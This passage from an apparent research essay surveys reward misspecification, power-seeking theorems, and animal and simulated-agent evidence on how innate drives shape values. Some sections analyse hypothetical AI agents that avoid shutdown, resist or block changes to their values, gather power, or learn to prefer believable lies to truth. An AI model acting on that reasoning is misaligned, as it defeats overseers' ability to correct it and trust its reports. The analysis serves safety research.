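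Skalse and colleagues tightened the connection between distance and loss with a family of distances called STARC. These also ignore changes to an action's payoff in particular outcomes that leave its average payoff the same. They rescale both reward functions to a standard size, so the distance is essentially the angle between them. The worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of this distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

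A STARC distance depends on the environment as well as on the reward functions, which matters for an AI that can change its environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent chooses it and seems to share the user's preferences. If A disappears, the agent chooses C, the outcome the user likes least. If actions had no effect on what happened, however, even opposite reward functions would lead to the same outcomes. An AI that invents new technology makes new outcomes possible, so a small distance between two reward functions could become large as the AI grows more capable.

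Nobody can yet calculate the distance between the human reward function and a proposed one, because nobody can write the human one down. The theorems assume that rewards depend only on states and actions, whereas in Byrnes's account the brain's rewards depend partly on thoughts. Still, they show that whether two reward functions are only slightly different depends on the world in which an agent will use them.

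### Leaving out one thing people care about

The distances treat all errors alike, but leaving something out is a particularly harmful error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising one without lowering another. They proved that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

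Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the objective. Suppose that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

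| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total the system maximizes | Total the designers care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system improves things by both standards, so designers who tested it only up to the second row would be pleased with the results. After that, it gives up increasing amounts of what it ignores for smaller gains. The last step raises its own total by 0.14 and lowers the designers' total by 1.86.

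Giving something too little weight can be much less harmful than leaving it out. If the objective gave diversity and well-being half their correct weight, the system would settle at about 3.2 for each of them and 6.3 for each of the other two. The designers' total would be 19, which is 5 per cent below the best possible. With a weight of zero, the total would be 29 per cent below the best possible, and there would be no diversity or well-being at all. But this depends on the curved trade-off in the example. If the system could always exchange one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, it would drive well-being to zero even at a weight of 0.99.

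How bad the final outcome is also depends on how low the neglected attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility can fall below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall low enough. Suffering could plausibly make human wellbeing fall very low.

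The model makes strong assumptions. The robot must optimize without limit, its objective must never change, and every neglected attribute must use up resources without helping the robot achieve that objective. But an AI that still needs workers and customers does benefit from people's well-being, so the theorem fits it less well than it fits an AI that no longer depends on people.

The assumptions also suggest remedies. If the robot could leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, any improvement in its objective would be a real improvement. This is hard to arrange when there are many attributes that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person could regularly update the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this brings steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people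 can react. The robot must also let the person change its objective.

### Why most reward functions favour open options

According to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an optimal agent often would stop the person. Alexander Turner, later one of the founders of shard theory, and his colleagues studied whether agents would seek power even if nobody gave them an instinct for it. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who doubt that they would.

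A hypothetical agent cares only about its long-run average reward. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it can reach any of three rooms and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so going right is best for three quarters of these reward functions. With 999 rooms, it would be best for 99.9 per cent.

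The general proof uses the same symmetry. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms gives a reward function that favours staying on. Going right is therefore best for at least as many of the rearrangements as going left, and extra rooms add more cases where it is best. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of final states by turning away but only one by carrying on. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, even though hardly any resemble the game's own score.

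This resolves part of LeCun and Russell's disagreement about the coffee robot. An optimal agent in such an environment will usually avoid shutdown, and it doesn't need a survival instinct to do so.

The theorem has important limits, several of which Turner and colleagues point out. "Most reward functions" counts every rearrangement equally, but designers try to write good reward functions rather than picking them at random. The results cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. A trained system may also pursue something other than its reward. Keeping options open also need not harm anyone. Turner and his co-authors conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who look far ahead will gather resources at other agents' expense.

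Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that an AI would want power so much, and mind the consequences so little, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no argument that establishes this.

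This seems to be a valid criticism of the theorem. But Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to lack the values that keep Thorstad out of the bank, unless someone builds in the social instincts. If he is right about that, the objection offers little reassurance about this kind of AI, though the theorem wouldn't support his conclusion if he were wrong.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Tarsney notes that the existing theorems make quite specific assumptions about agents' goals and the choices they face, and tries to avoid those assumptions. Tarsney finds that power is useful for most goals, but that in many situations we can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, one option might bring money and another votes. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is firmer if it has a good chance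 of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

### The same rewards and different wants

An optimal agent's reward function determines its goals, but a brain-like AI acts on its value function, which it learns from its own limited experience. Suppose two AIs have the same human-like reward function and the same learning rate of 0.5. Working alone gives a reward of 1. Working with a partner gives a reward of 2, or 0 if the partner cheats. Each AI initially values both options at 0.5.

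The first AI meets a cheat on its first attempt, so its value for partnership falls to 0.25. It works alone from then on, and comes to value that at nearly 1. The second AI meets an honest partner, so its value for partnership rises to 1.25, then to 1.63 after another honest partner. It would now take two cheats in a row to make it work alone. Chance early encounters have made one AI solitary and the other sociable. The first would discover its mistake if it occasionally tried a new partner at random, but some experiments are too dangerous or expensive to repeat.

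What a learner is thinking when a reward arrives also matters. Byrnes's first approximation is that the brain credits whatever thought is active at that moment. Two people who win the same prize may therefore learn different lessons if one was thinking about hard work and the other about lucky clothing. He also thinks the brain doesn't clearly separate means from ends. He used to take out his phone to check Twitter, and after a while he found himself taking it out for no reason.

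Two AIs can learn different values even from identical training, because different goals can fit the same rewards. Suppose a teacher rewards an AI with 1 for each true report, and during training the teacher also believes every true report. The AI values a report at a if it is true, plus b if the teacher believes it. Any a and b that add up to 1 predict the rewards perfectly. If both weights start at zero, they rise together and end at 0.5 each. If earlier experience has raised b to 0.8 but left a at zero, they end at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The two AIs behave identically in training. But given a choice between a believable lie and a truth that nobody will believe, the first AI is indifferent, whereas the second values the lie at 0.9 and the truth at 0.1. Experimenters have produced similar errors in simple game-playing agents.

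More training could correct such errors, but an AI might not allow it. Tarsney uses the stock example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If something changed it to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to changes that come from the AI's own reward function. A brain-like AI that understands how it learns can foresee that certain experiences would change what it wants, and it will judge that change by what it wants now. It could avoid those experiences, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug, or switch off part of its own learning.

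How soon an AI finds a way to stop its values from declining also matters. In the earlier example, teachers have trained an AI to value sharing at 1, and it loses a tenth of the remaining value each time sharing goes unrewarded. If it finds a way to stop the decline after 5 unrewarded occasions, the value stays at 0.59. If it takes 20 occasions, the value stays at 0.12.

### How long reward should shape wants

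Designers themselves could also decide to stop letting reward reshape an AI's wants. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, compares this reshaping to sculpting and sees dangers both in stopping too soon and in continuing too long.

For example, after early training, the report-writing AI's concern for truth is 0.5 or 0.1, depending on its initial weights. How this changes later depends on what the reward function measures, which becomes clear only when the AI starts to encounter believable lies and truths that are hard to believe.

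| What the reward function measures | Concern for truth if learning stops early | Concern for truth if learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the report is true | 0.5 or 0.1 | 1 |
| Whether the teacher believes it | 0.5 or 0.1 | 0 |

Stopping learning early preserves wants that the AI acquired by accident, which is a drawback if the reward function is right because further learning would have removed them. But if the reward function is flawed, further learning removes any honesty the AI picked up by luck and leaves it wanting only to be believed. The flawed reward function is the more realistic case, because a real teacher can reward only what the teacher believes, unless the teacher eventually finds out about every lie. In that case, stopping early is better for honesty, but the designers must then rely on wants that they didn't choose and can't easily inspect.

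Stopping all such learning would also make the AI much less useful. If its value function handles means and ends in the same way, freezing it would prevent the AI from learning that a new tool is worth using. Designers could instead freeze only certain wants, such as the wish to be honest, but they would first need to find those wants inside the AI. The AI would also eventually face questions that its early training never covered, such as whether a flattering edit to a photograph counts as a lie, and its reward function would no longer help to settle them.

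People's values depend partly on the fact that their reward function hasn't finished shaping their wants. For example, someone who has never tried an addictive drug has wants that fit the human reward function less closely than an addict's do, and most of us think this person is better off. An AI with an exact copy of the human reward function might not keep such loosely fitting wants for long, because at the speed Byrnes estimates, it could live through a thousand years of experience in one year of ours. Its wants could then fit the human reward function more closely than any person's ever have, and it might not share the values that people hold only because their own wants fit less closely.

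## Evidence from brains, people and animals

The best test of Byrnes's argument would be to raise two brains with the same learning algorithm but different reward functions in the same home. Nobody can do that with people, but experimenters can change a single drive in an animal, and researchers can make rougher comparisons between species, upbringings and individual people. Each of these has flaws, usually because something besides the reward function also differs.

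### Drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem

If the steering subsystem contains a long list of specific rules, it probably needs more cell types than the learning subsystem does. In December 2023, two teams published atlases of the mouse brain that allow a rough check of this prediction.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, recorded which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice. They kept dividing the nuclei into groups as long as at least three genes distinguished one group from another, which gave 4,998 cell types, 97 per cent of them neuronal. They then mapped many of these types onto slices of one mouse's brain and counted how many it took to account for 95 per cent of the mapped points in each region. The number was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla.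 These regions, the hypothalamus and the three parts of the brainstem, are mainly in Byrnes's steering subsystem.

Marblestone argues in *Asterisk* that the theory would predict this. A learner needs only a generic scaffold and a learning rule, but its teacher needs detailed information about the life the animal will lead.

The second atlas makes the count harder to interpret. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about four million cells into 5,322 groups. They found that the lower part of the brain has more types of neuron than the upper part, which includes the cortex, but that its types are much more closely related to each other. Merging closely related types would therefore shrink the difference in count. The atlases also show where the genome has specified a lot of detail but not what that detail is for,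 and many brainstem cells may have nothing to do with reward because they control breathing, chewing or eye movements.

Switching cells on and off is a better way to find that out. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) did this for the need for company in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. The study's 2023 preprint describes separating female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then measuring how much they interacted when reunited. The longer the separation, the more eagerly most mice sought contact. But two of the six strains tested showed little or no increase, and one, FVB, showed a very large one, which suggests that genes set how much company a mouse needs.

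The experimenters then recorded from a small region of the hypothalamus. About a quarter of the neurons that responded were active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing as soon as it had company. Switching these neurons on with light made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided the chamber where the experimenters switched the neurons on, so the signal seems unpleasant. Switching the neurons off in isolated mice weakened the rebound. A second group of neurons became active on reunion. Mice preferred the chamber where the experimenters stimulated this second group, which connects to a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons.

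The mice's need for company looks a lot like a term in a reward function that penalizes being alone and makes company a relief. The signal that satisfies this need is fairly crude, because the mice did not register that others were there without touch.

This is limited evidence of kindness, because a mouse can want company without caring how its companion feels. Byrnes has proposed a circuit for sympathy, but it is still a hypothesis. The link between cells and behaviour is also not always simple. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* reports an experiment on neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus, also in isolated female mice. Temporarily silencing the neurons made the mice less inclined to investigate others, but destroying them did not. Perhaps other cells take over when the loss is permanent.

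### The salt experiment

The loneliness study shows that innate circuits can push an animal towards something, and an experiment with salt shows that they can also override what the animal has learned.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, fitted 12 rats with tubes leading into their mouths. Each time a certain metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, the rats then received a dose of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater, which they found disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

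The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day, the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it reappeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They treated the other two levers as before.

A simple temporal difference learner would not do this. Suppose that the lever's learned value is −1, that salt is now worth +1 because the body needs it, and that the learning rate is 0.5. The lever's value stays at −1 until the learner tastes salt in its new condition, then rises to 0 after the first taste and 0.5 after the second. The learner would therefore begin to approach the lever only after two tastes, whereas the rats approached it before tasting any salt in their new condition.

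Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula in which the state of the brain adjusts the learned value r when the animal meets the cue. In simplified form, the adjusted value is r + log κ (kappa). In the rats' normal state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the salt lever stays repulsive. With r = −1, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 2.7. κ must apply specifically to salt, because otherwise the lever that was followed by nothing would have become attractive too.

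Byrnes explains the specificity in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). In his account, the learning subsystem predicts that salt is coming whether or not the rat needs it. The steering subsystem receives this prediction and applies an innate rule to it, roughly that salt is good if the body is short of it. A salt shortage can kill, so an animal that had to learn the rule by trial and error might die before learning it. Other modellers have also included the body's needs in the reward calculation. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes a standard reinforcement learner and adds a drive term that measures how far the body is from its proper balance.

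Five days later, once the rats had recovered their salt balance, the lever attracted them less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again. Their attraction to the lever rose and fell with their need for salt, without new learning.

Dopamine's role in salt appetite is not entirely clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt depending on whether the animal needs it. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum closely associated with motivation, had no effect on the appetite for salt.

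Another experiment seems to contradict the salt result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though thirsty rats should prefer sugar water. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Rats apparently have to learn from experience that a drink is especially good when they're thirsty.

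Robinson and Berridge think the difference is that their lever was a cue that could itself become attractive, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to choose an action from memory of its results. Byrnes puts more weight on timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt came at once, but a rat in the other experiment had to press its lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He suggests the innate circuits receive strong predictions about what is about to happen and very weak ones about anything later or less direct.

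A result from Balleine's earlier work supports him. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when full but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. Their current hunger controlled how often they opened the flap, while the learned value of the food controlled how much they pressed the lever.

The salt experiment shows that an innate drive can instantly reverse a learned aversion when the outcome is seconds away. If Byrnes is right about timing, this has limited relevance to human values, because most of what people call values concerns distant or abstract outcomes, such as keeping a promise that falls due next year. Even in his account, people judge such outcomes mainly by a learned estimate of value, and innate drives matter mainly through how they trained that estimate.

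### One gene in a vole

Prairie voles and meadow voles are small, closely related rodents that look alike. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and both parents care for the young, whereas meadow voles are promiscuous and mostly solitary. This makes the two species about the closest natural example of similar learners with different social drives.

Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, tried to make meadow voles more like prairie voles. Prairie voles have many more receptors than meadow voles for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, a reward region deep in the front of the brain. The researchers used a harmless virus to carry the prairie vole's gene for this receptor into the same region in adult male meadow voles. This roughly tripled the number of receptors there, to about the prairie vole's level.

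Each male then spent 24 hours with a receptive female. Afterwards he had three hours in which he could huddle with her or with an unfamiliar female. All 11 treated males spent more time huddling with their partner, as did 12 of the 20 controls. Eleven of the controls had received an irrelevant gene, and in the other nine the injection had missed its target. If treated males had been no more likely than controls to prefer their partner, the chance of all 11 doing so would have been about 0.4 per cent.

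Lim and colleagues then gave the males a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor before their time with the female. The preference disappeared, as it does in prairie voles given the same drug. The new receptors therefore seem to work through the reward system the meadow voles already had. Lim and colleagues suggest that the vasopressin signal links the reward of mating to the partner's individual smell. If so, the males would still have to learn who their partner was, but the new receptors would make them prefer her.

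This is probably the closest any experiment has come to changing one drive while leaving the learning system unchanged. The animals were adult meadow voles, so their brains had already developed, and their upbringing was unchanged. But the gene did not give them all of a prairie vole's family behavior. In a smaller test, with six males in each group, the treated males approached pups sooner but did not retrieve them sooner or spend more time licking and huddling with them. Similarly, wild prairie voles in Kansas form pairs as readily as those in Illinois but provide much less paternal care. Pair bonding and paternal care seem to be different drives, so an engineer who copied one would not get the other as well.

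Researchers long thought that oxytocin, another hormone, played a similar role, because drugs that block its receptor prevent prairie voles from bonding. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* by editing the receptor's gene to breed three lines of voles with no working receptor. After a week with a mate, males and females of all three lines still preferred the mate to a stranger. They also cared for their young, although mothers without the receptor weaned fewer and lighter pups than normal mothers.

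This doesn't overturn the meadow vole result, because the two experiments concern different receptors. But it shows how easy it is to mistake one part of a mechanism for the whole. The drugs might have blocked something besides the oxytocin receptor, or oxytocin might also act through the vasopressin receptor. In Science News' *Prairie voles can find partners just fine without the ‘love hormone’ oxytocin*, the biologist Larry Young, who co-authored the 2004 study and whose group repeated the 2023 result, suggested timing as another explanation. A drug given to an adult vole blocks a signal its brain has always had, whereas the brain of a vole born without the receptor may have developed another way to form a bond.

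Later work found that the receptor does make a difference, but a subtler one. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025), normal females preferred their partner after six hours together and normal males after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those points but developed one later. Even after bonding, females without the receptor were friendlier to strange males than normal females were. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), which compared groups of 8 to 11 voles, found that at first meetings with the opposite sex, females without the receptor were less sociable than normal and males without it were more sociable.

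So the brain can produce much the same social behaviour through more than one mechanism. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to build social drives into a machine, since it suggests that they wouldn't have to copy every molecule. But evolution presumably also provided the mechanisms that replaced the missing receptor. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a vole's general ability to learn would produce a pair bond by itself.

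### Wolves, dogs and a chimpanzee

The vole experiments change the animals' drives but not their upbringing. People have also tried the reverse, giving animals an upbringing their ancestors never had.

Dogs descend from wolves, and people have bred them for thousands of years, partly for how they behave towards us. Researchers have therefore raised wolf pups by hand, from before their eyes opened, and compared them with dogs. Both become tame, but when they can't open a box of food, dogs tend to look round at a nearby person, whereas wolves are more likely to keep working on the box. Dog puppies are also better at following a pointing finger, even if they have had less contact with people than the wolves have.

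Other results suggest a smaller difference between wolves and dogs. Hand-raised wolves can tell the person who raised them from a stranger, and many clearly prefer that person's company. Some learn to follow pointing, and a few wolf pups have fetched a ball for someone they had never met. Upbringing evidently has a large effect on wolves' behavior, though the effect varies between individuals.

Breeding seems to explain at least some of what remains, but the comparison can't show which drives it changed, or whether it changed only drives. Dogs may be less afraid of people. A puppy that isn't nervous will spend more time near people and have more chances to learn from them, so a small difference in fear could grow into a large difference in social skill. That difference would still come from innate drives, but not from an innate fondness for people.

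In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee named Gua into their home and raised her beside their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could, giving them the same clothes, meals, kisses and lessons. Gua learned to eat with a spoon, and at first she responded to spoken requests better than Donald did. But she never learned to speak, and Donald began to copy her barks for food.

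Gua, who is sometimes cited against the proposal to raise an AI in a loving family, does show that a human home can't turn every clever animal into a person. But she was one animal, the experiment ended while she was still an infant, and nobody tested whether she shared her family's values. A chimpanzee also has a smaller cortex than a person and a vocal tract poorly suited to speech, so her reward function was far from the only difference between her and Donald. Donald may be the more interesting subject, because both children had somebody to imitate, but he was the one who picked up the other's calls. A stronger innate drive to imitate could explain this.

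### Psychopathy

Psychologists more often use the term "psychopathy" for the people Byrnes calls high-functioning sociopaths. The trait covers callousness, manipulation and impulsive behaviour, and psychologists score it from interviews, records or questionnaires.

The evidence mostly supports Byrnes's claim that such people understand moral values. People with high scores usually give much the same answers as everyone else when asked whether various acts are wrong, and the average differences are small. They differ more in what they feel and do. They tend to react less to other people's fear and pain, feel less guilt, and break rules more often.

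These findings call for caution because a questionnaire can't distinguish somebody who thinks an act is wrong from somebody who only knows that other people think so, and internalists about moral motivation rely on that distinction. Many of the samples also consist of prisoners, who may have reasons to give the approved answer. Finally, the differences in judgement are small rather than zero, so psychopathy may come with a slight difference in judgement as well as a large one in concern.

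Researchers also can't assume that the learning algorithm is the same. Some people with high scores are poor at learning to avoid punishment. If they are also slow to connect a frightened face with what they have just done, they could grow up callous in much the same way as people with a weak drive to avoid distressing others, even if their own drive is fairly normal.

These people do show that intelligence, language and a human upbringing are not enough to guarantee concern for others. Many of them grew up in families and communities that taught them right from wrong, and they remember the lessons. But they still have most human drives, including the wish for status and company. An AI with only curiosity and a drive to increase a bank balance would differ from an ordinary person much more than they do.

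### What twins can and cannot show

Researchers can estimate how much genes contribute to differences in values by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. In the simplest model, the correlation between identical twins is h + c, where h is the share of the differences due to genes and c is the share due to the common home. For fraternal twins it is h/2 + c. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives h.

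Suppose researchers ask pairs of twins how much they value helping others, and the answers correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal ones. Then h, the share of variation attributed to genes, is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4, and c, the share attributed to the twins' shared environment, is 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05. The remaining 0.55 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

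Studies of personal values usually attribute a moderate share of the differences between people to genes, and often a surprisingly small share to the home they grew up in. The genetic share, h, measures only what makes people differ, so it can't show whether drives matter more than upbringing in giving people values at all. For example, nearly everyone has two legs for genetic reasons, but differences in the number of legs people have are mostly due to accidents. Similarly, if everyone were born with exactly the same drive for sympathy, that drive would add nothing to h, even if nobody could become kind without it.

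Twin studies don't measure the effect of a shared culture either. Twins who grow up in one country share its language, its laws and most of its moral ideas with the other twins in the study, so these can't explain why some pairs differ from others. Twin studies are therefore least informative about the two things that matter most here, the drives and the culture that practically all twins share. An AI with an invented reward function would lack such drives, and the hope that human surroundings would make up for this depends on the effect of that culture. The genes that contribute to h could also affect learning rather than drives.

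### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

A few cases suggest that growing up to care about others depends on the cortex as well as on social drives from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Doctors have described people whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were two years old. Some of them grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but lied, stole and showed little remorse. As adults, they reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

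People who suffer similar damage as adults can also become irresponsible and insensitive, but they can usually still explain what is right and why. The most likely reason for the difference is that they learned this before the damage, and that the prefrontal cortex is needed more for acquiring moral knowledge than for storing it.

In Byrnes's scheme, the prefrontal cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, so these cases count against the view that the right innate drives are enough. A child may feel something like sympathy or shame and still need a working prefrontal cortex to connect that feeling to particular people, actions and rules. There are very few such cases, however, and the damage may also have cut connections through which the cortex and the steering subsystem influence each other. Poor impulse control could also explain much of the bad behaviour, though it wouldn't so easily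 explain the childish reasoning.

Engineers could therefore copy the main principles of how the brain learns, add accurate versions of human social instincts, and still leave out some feature of the prefrontal cortex that moral learning depends on. They might not notice the omission, since these patients often had normal intelligence.

### Weighing drives against learning

The animal experiments are the best support for Byrnes's second premise, that all wants come from reward. When experimenters altered a salt signal or the receptors for one hormone, the animals' wants changed quickly, and in the voles a whole style of social behaviour changed too. Nobody has produced a comparable change by upbringing alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because researchers have done far fewer experiments on upbringing, since raising an animal in a strange culture takes years and giving it a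 virus or an injection takes minutes.

The results fit badly with a version of the opposing view in which surroundings supply the values and almost any reward function will do. They are compatible with a more modest version, in which a crude signal, such as touch or a partner's smell, can lead an animal to form an attachment to a particular individual, and the animal has to learn who that individual is. Shard theorists could reasonably say that this is what they meant. But in each case the crude signal was social, and evolution had supplied it.

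No animal or person in these studies completely lacked social drives. Even a solitary meadow vole mates and raises young, and a person with very little sympathy usually still cares what others think of them. So the evidence doesn't rule out Cannell's or Millidge's idea that some concern for others might arise from general learning in a mind that started without social drives. Designers can build an artificial agent without these drives, and they can change its reward function while keeping the rest of the learner the same.

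## Evidence from artificial agents and language models

Since 2018, several research groups have built artificial agents with the same learning algorithm but different social rewards. Most of these agents live in very simple simulated worlds, but their designers know their exact reward functions, unlike those of voles or people.

### Agents that differ in their rewards

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind put groups of five agents into two video games in which selfish play ruins the outcome for the whole group. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and they never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare.

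Some agents were rewarded only by apples. Others had extra terms, which Hughes and colleagues adapted from an economic model of fairness:

U = r − (α/4)A − (β/4)B

Here r is the agent's own reward. A is the sum of how far each of the other four agents is ahead of it, and B is the sum of how far it is ahead of each of them, both measured by recent rewards. The weight α works like envy, and β works like guilt.

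The values that worked best were 5 for α, the weight on envy, and 0.05 for β, the weight on guilt. Suppose that four agents have recently earned 2 each and a fifth, greedy agent has earned 10. If the greedy agent has the guilt term, it loses 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4. If one of the others has the envy term, it loses 5/4 × 8 = 10. Agents in these games can also fine each other, which takes 1 from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. An envious agent that fines the greedy one drops to 1, so it loses 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 for being behind the other three. With the 1 it gave up to impose the fine, its total loss is 4.75 instead of 10.

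Ordinary agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did well because two of them consistently cleared a lot of waste, whereas envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could make a group's harvest sustainable by fining the others, though this did everyone a lot of harm. When the experimenters delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared, apparently because the agents needed a prompt penalty for behaviour whose harm came much later.

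Some smaller tests separated the two drives more clearly. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave their own apples to a neighbour, which ordinary agents never did. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained none themselves. Guilt made the agents generous and envy made them spiteful, although both drives could be mistaken for a sense of fairness.

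All these agents could observe how much the others were earning. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tested whether seeing another agent's need is enough to produce help. Its simulation is based on monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, either eats food or passes it to the Partner, which can't get food any other way. Each agent's energy is high or low, and an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low on each step it gets no food. The Possessor's discomfort is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low, and its reward is any reduction in discomfort.

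In some runs, Yoshida and Man added the Partner's discomfort, multiplied by a weight w of 0.5, to the Possessor's own. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes. If it passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing 2.94, an average loss of 0.29, and it gains 2.94w from the Partner's relief. A Possessor that looks one step ahead therefore does better by passing whenever w is above 0.1. When w is 0, passing is never better, even if the Possessor can see that the Partner is starving.

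The trained agents behaved as this calculation suggests. Across 20 runs of each condition, Possessors without the added term rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy. Among Possessors with the term, those that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food all the time, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

About six months later, the same researchers made the task harder in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). The Possessor carries food along a corridor and has to read the Partner's state from an artificial facial expression, which is five numbers that a fixed network computes from the Partner's energy. The Possessor learns to decode its own expressions, then applies the same decoder to the Partner's. This resembles Millidge's idea that empathy generalizes from oneself to others, and the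 Possessor did learn to understand its Partner this way. But when the Possessor could only see the expression, both agents survived for an average of 356 steps. They survived for 2,147 steps when the decoded discomfort entered the Possessor's reward instead, and for 2,625 with both. The Possessor's concern for the Partner came from the weight w, which the experimenters had written in.

In another version, both agents roamed a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Even selfish agents might have gained from helping each other, but agents without the added term didn't learn to do so. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so they may have failed mainly because mutual help was hard to discover, rather than because it had little value.

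An agent can also help others without any concern for them, as an experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The experiment is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The task gives the agent 1 for reaching a goal, subtracts 0.01 for each step, and gives nothing for a rescue. An agent with only this reward saved the trapped person in 98.7 per cent of episodes on a map where the vat stood in its way, because smashing the vat was a shortcut, but it never saved anyone on a map where the vat stood to one side.

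Tong and colleagues then added an empathy term, which raised the rescue rate on the second map to 99.8 per cent. The term depends on the agent's estimate of how bad it would be to be where the trapped person is, which the agent can make because it can get stuck in a vat too. When they used a penalty for damage without the empathy term, the rescue rate on the first map fell from 98.7 to 0.3 per cent.

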